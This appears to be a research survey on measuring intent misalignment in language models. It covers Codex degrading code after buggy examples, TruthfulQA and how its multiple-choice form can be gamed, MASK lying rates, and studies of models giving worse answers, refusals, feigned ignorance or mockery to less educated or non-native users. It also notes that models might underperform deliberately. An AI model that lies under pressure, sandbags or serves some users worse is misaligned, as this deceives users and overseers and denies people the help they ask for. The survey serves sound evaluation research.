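A model can also fail on an ordinary request that it understands and could have carried out well. This is intent misalignment, and Barnes's definition of it leads to a test with three steps. Suppose a coding assistant writes a buggy function for a beginner. To show that this is an alignment failure, researchers have to establish that:

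1. The model can do the task. For example, it writes the function correctly when the surrounding code looks professional.
2. The model understands the request. It can tell a user who wants working code from one who wants faulty code, such as a teacher preparing a debugging exercise.
3. The model still gives the beginner a worse function, and does so more often than chance would explain.

Researchers often assume, without testing, that the model understands the request. But if the model mistook the beginner's request for a debugging exercise, better comprehension would fix the problem.

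### Which improvements count as evidence

The usual way to find intent misalignment is to change the prompt or the training and see whether the output improves. Steinhardt's call listed some improvements that would be evidence of it and some that would not:

| Change that improves the output | Evidence of intent misalignment? |
|---|---|
| Adding "use unreal engine", the name of a graphics engine, to a request for a picture | Yes |
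| Surrounding the task with a professional's code instead of a beginner's | Yes |
| Presenting the task as a text to complete instead of an instruction | Yes |
| Writing the request in standard English instead of a dialect the model knows | Yes |
| Training the model on the dataset used in the test | No |
| Giving clearer or more precise instructions | No |
| Training the model on the general format of such tasks | Unclear |

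One test is whether the change would have helped a competent person. A programmer also writes better code from a more precise specification, so a model's improvement there is no evidence about its alignment. The case of training on the format is unclear because the training may have taught the model to understand the request. Even the graphics engine example is debatable, since an artist could reasonably take those words as a request for a certain style.

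### Codex and the buggy examples

An appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) contains one of the first measurements of this kind. The paper introduced Codex, OpenAI's family of code-writing models. Codex had learned to continue code from GitHub, where poor code tends to follow poor code, so the researchers expected it to match the quality of the code it was given.

The experiment used 158 short programming problems with automatic tests. Thirty of them had a solution written to contain a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. The model attempted each new problem in three conditions: after three solved problems with correct solutions, after three with subtly buggy solutions, and with no examples.

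Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so it could write better code than it ordinarily did.

The evidence is good for the first and third steps but weaker for the second. The researchers assumed, without testing, that a little training would teach Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code. They also considered whether the buggy examples had simply confused the model, which would be a failure of robustness. They thought this unlikely because GitHub is full of bugs like the ones they had planted. The argument is sensible, but a direct test would have been better.

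### TruthfulQA and why its trend reversed

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) looked for the same kind of imitation in answers to questions. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but useless answer.

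The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that didn't involve a misconception, so the wording probably doesn't explain why they were less truthful.

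The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions could have exaggerated the trend. They dropped questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. Dropping those questions lowers the largest GPT-3's score in particular. It explains the same trend in GPT-Neo/J less convincingly, because they did not use those models to select questions.

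TruthfulQA does not include the first step of the test, so a false answer could come from a model that never learned the truth. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that it was hard to establish what a model "knows". They found that the prompt's wording changed how often GPT-3 was truthful, but not how often it was both truthful and informative. Better prompts therefore mostly produced more answers like "No comment", which count as truthful. This shows that GPT-3 could avoid some of its falsehoods, but not that it could have replaced them with facts.

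#### Why scores came to follow ability

The trend reversed in later models, and Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores had become highly correlated with general ability. The most likely reason is that developers began training models to give answers that people approve of. Lin and colleagues had predicted that falsehoods would increase in models that only imitate web text, and had recommended training on other objectives. Once a model no longer repeats what people commonly write, its score depends mostly on whether it knows the facts, and more capable models know more facts.

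In the multiple-choice version, the correct answer can also often be guessed from the answer options alone. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions. A model that is good at guessing which answers a test counts as correct could therefore score well even if it believes the misconceptions.

The benchmark's creators responded with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, which gives each question one true and one false answer, similar in length and format where possible. They thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably already close to human performance on it. But *Judging by the Cover* reports that six surface features, including word count and the number of negations, still help distinguish true answers from false ones without the question. TruthfulQA was a good measurement of how 2021 models imitated people,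 but a high score today is weak evidence about intent misalignment.

### Checking statements against beliefs

The honesty benchmark MASK checks what a model believes, which TruthfulQA does not. After putting the model under pressure, the researchers ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, so that it has no reason to lie. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. A judge model then extracts the claim from each answer, and a program checks whether the claim made under pressure contradicts the belief. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* notes that belief questions are unnecessary when a test supplies the facts in the prompt.

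Among the leading models that Ren and colleagues listed in 2025, lying rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, because models also often evaded the question, which does not count as lying.

Two checks support the method. The automatic verdicts agreed with human labels on 86.4% of 150 sampled examples. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether it had lied. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts 83.6% of the time.

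#### Honesty and scale

Across the 27 models in the paper, the rank correlation with training compute was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to lie more. This looks worse than the paper's headline, which is that larger models are not more honest.

Part of this could come from the scoring, because a model cannot count as lying on an example where it has no consistent belief, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small model has a belief on 50% of the examples and contradicts it in 60% of those cases, while a large model has a belief on 90% and contradicts it in 50%. Their lying rates across all examples would be 30% and 45%, so the large model would look less honest even though it contradicts its beliefs less often. Dividing by the number of examples on which the model has a belief removes this effect, so that rate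 is better for comparing model sizes.

MASK fits Barnes's definition only in the tests where the model's lie goes against the wishes of the person it is serving. This requirement is where MASK fits least well, because in some tests somebody asked for the lie.

### Worse answers for some users

In Steinhardt's examples of the beginner and the dialect speaker, the model's answer depends on who is asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on all 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 school science questions, all multiple-choice, with a short biography of the user before each question. Each model also answered without a biography, which showed how well it could do.

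On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for users described as less educated or as non-native speakers of English. On the science questions, the drop for less educated users was clear only for Claude. Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when it was given no user biography. Some of its replies mocked the user's English.

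Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human feedback could be part of the cause, though they didn't test this. Judges who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and models may learn to give such answers to people who seem uninformed. The effect may also have been exaggerated, because language models wrote most of the biographies and the researchers acknowledge that these were caricatures.

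#### Irrelevant facts about the user

Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, tested six models on five sets of factual questions. They added either a description of someone likely to ask the question or a random description, and instructed the models to be objective. The effect was largest on yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research:

| Model | No description | Likely asker | Random person |
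|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.2% | 47.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45.0% | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2% | 55.0% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 48.0% | 46.3% | 39.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4% | 50.8% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1% | 47.8% | 41.8% |

Claude 3 Sonnet scored 18.1%, well below the 33% expected from random guessing, which suggests that it often declined to answer. One model told a professional swimmer that it did not know who invented the hovercraft, although it named the inventor when given no information about the user. Among 2,000 cases where adding a random description changed whether the answer was correct, the most common pattern was claiming not to know, which occurred in 868 cases.

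This is strong evidence of intent misalignment, because the question is the same and a swimmer wants the same answer as anyone else. Describing a likely asker improved several models' accuracy, but this result is harder to interpret because the description may have helped them understand the question.

The effect of the user's apparent reading level was smaller. On the same biomedical questions, Claude 3 Sonnet was right 31.0% of the time for users with a basic reading level and 40.8% for advanced readers. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 51.1% and 52.2%. Akpinar and colleagues found that the more advanced models generally varied less with the description, but all six models are now old.

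#### Less fluent English

People rarely give a model their biography, but their writing shows how fluent they are. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests in Chinese for help with writing and had a model translate each one into English several times, at different levels of skill in content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation). They gave a sample of 5,000 of the resulting 190,911 prompts to 34 open models, and another model graded the responses from 1 to 5.

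Raising one aspect of fluency by one level on a four-level scale was associated with an improvement of 0.04 to 0.14 points. A model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. If the effect is linear, raising the most influential aspect from the lowest level to the highest would be associated with about the same improvement as a hundredfold increase in model size.

Not all of this is evidence of misalignment. "Content" includes how fully the user develops an idea, so a prompt with a low content score may contain less information, and a better response to clearer instructions isn't evidence of misalignment. Mechanics is better evidence, because a spelling mistake seldom hides what someone wants. It had one of the larger effects, which remained when the researchers compared pairs of requests with similar meanings. However, better grammar was associated with slightly worse responses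 in that comparison.

The grades are also imprecise. Their correlation with human ratings was 0.55 on a sample of 100 responses. People rated the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, so some of the less fluent prompts may have asked for something slightly different.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers give a model 200 coding tasks, once surrounded by an expert's code and once by a beginner's. It solves 160 with the expert-style prompts and 136 with the beginner-style ones:

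| | Solved with beginner style | Failed with beginner style | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with expert style | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| Failed with expert style | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 136 | 64 | 200 |

As with two models that take the same items, only the results that differ count: the 30 tasks lost and the 6 gained when the style changes from expert to beginner. McNemar's test, which Akpinar and colleagues also used, squares the difference between these numbers and divides by their sum:

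(30 − 6)² / (30 + 6) = 24² / 36 = 16.

If style made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a split as uneven as 30 to 6 less than 0.01% of the time. The model's solve rate is 12 percentage points lower with the beginner's code, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 18 points.

Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the gap, but the test doesn't rule out any of these:

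| Rival explanation | A way to check it |
|---|---|
| The beginner's prompt leaves out information | Ask professional programmers to solve the tasks from both prompts |
| Unusual code confuses the model | Ask the model to find and fix the bugs in the beginner's code |
| The beginner wants something else, such as simpler code | Show beginners both solutions and ask which they prefer |
| The program fails the tests for a trivial reason, such as a different function name | Read the 30 failed solutions |
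| The expert's prompts are longer, and length itself helps | Compare prompts of equal length |

A commenter on Barnes's post noted more generally that people prefer working code if everything else is equal, but may also want it to be short, clear or elegant. A model that does worse on one of these qualities could be making a trade-off that the user would accept. Few beginners in this example would accept a program that doesn't work because it is easier to read, but the objection matters more for essays and advice.

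If the gap remains after all these checks, the researchers still need to show that the model can recognize that the beginner wants working code. They could mix in requests from teachers who want deliberate bugs and ask the model to label each request with the kind of code the user wants. A high score on beginners alone wouldn't be enough, because a model that always answered "working code" would get one too.

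### What counts as being capable

In the worked example, the expert-style prompts show that the model can do most of the tasks. Prompting is the easiest way to show this, but the evidence should come from a whole set of tasks, because a model that guesses on four-option questions gets about a quarter of them right. Anyone who looked only at the correct answers would conclude that the model knew them.

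A small amount of fine-tuning can also reveal a skill, provided the training doesn't teach that skill. In an example from a reply in the discussion of *Call for research on evaluating alignment*, if a little training on three-digit sums makes a model better at one-digit sums, the model could probably add single digits all along. According to the reply, there is no precise rule for how little training is little enough. A useful control would be the same amount of training on something the model can't already know, such as the rules of an invented game. If the model learns the rules, that amount of training might also have taught it to add.

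Researchers can also look for evidence of the skill inside the model. Barnes suggested trying to predict which lines of code contain bugs from the model's uncertainty about each line. If this works, the model has information about the bugs even when its output doesn't mention them.

Changing a model's internal activity gives more direct evidence that it can produce better outputs. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used this method to raise the share of honest answers that Llama-3.3-70B gave on MASK from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. The method was meant to make the model more honest, not to teach it the facts in the test, so the model was probably already capable of many of those honest answers.

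#### The limits of outside behaviour

The definition in the Codex paper also allows the argument that if a model can do a task that requires some skill, it must have that skill. A commenter on Barnes's post objected that observed behaviour alone can't show which capability a task uses. For example, a model that correctly predicts the output of a buggy program must be using information that implies there is a bug, but it may have no separate ability to find bugs and so be unable to report one.

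The reply accepted that the argument needs some assumptions about what happens inside the model. It also pointed out that people use subconscious knowledge that they can't put into words. The safest course is to require that the model produce the better output under some condition, as Codex did after correct examples.

A failed task is much weaker evidence of what a model can do than a solved one. The model failed 34 of the 200 tasks with both styles, but it might have solved some of them with a third style, more attempts or a little fine-tuning. A model might also underperform deliberately, which would look the same as a lack of skill. Any measured gap between what a model does and what it can do is therefore likely to be too small.

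### How these tests do on the four checks

These tests are strongest in their relevance, because they require evidence that the model could have done better. They also apply to everyday use, since a company could run the worked example on its own product with prompts from its customers.

The data cover a narrower range of cases than the everyday setting suggests. Most of the tests use short questions or single requests, and models wrote many of the user descriptions and all of the less fluent prompts. Zhou and colleagues started from real requests, but only for writing tasks in Chinese. None of the studies tested agents, although an agent that works for hours in a badly written codebase is in much the same position as Codex after three buggy examples.

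The paired design is very sound because it holds the task fixed and changes only the prompt, but it is hard to change a prompt's style without also changing the information in it. This is easiest when adding irrelevant facts about the user and hardest when varying fluency, so the swimmer's question is more convincing than a badly organized request for an essay.

These studies are weakest as a basis for forecasting. The gap between what Codex could do and what it did grew with model size. Falsehoods in TruthfulQA also grew with model size, but only until developers changed how they trained their models. None of these studies gives a law for how the gap changes with ability. To find one, researchers would have to try equally hard to get the best performance out of every model. If they tried harder with the largest models, they would find more hidden skill in them, and the gap would appear to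 grow even if it had stayed the same.
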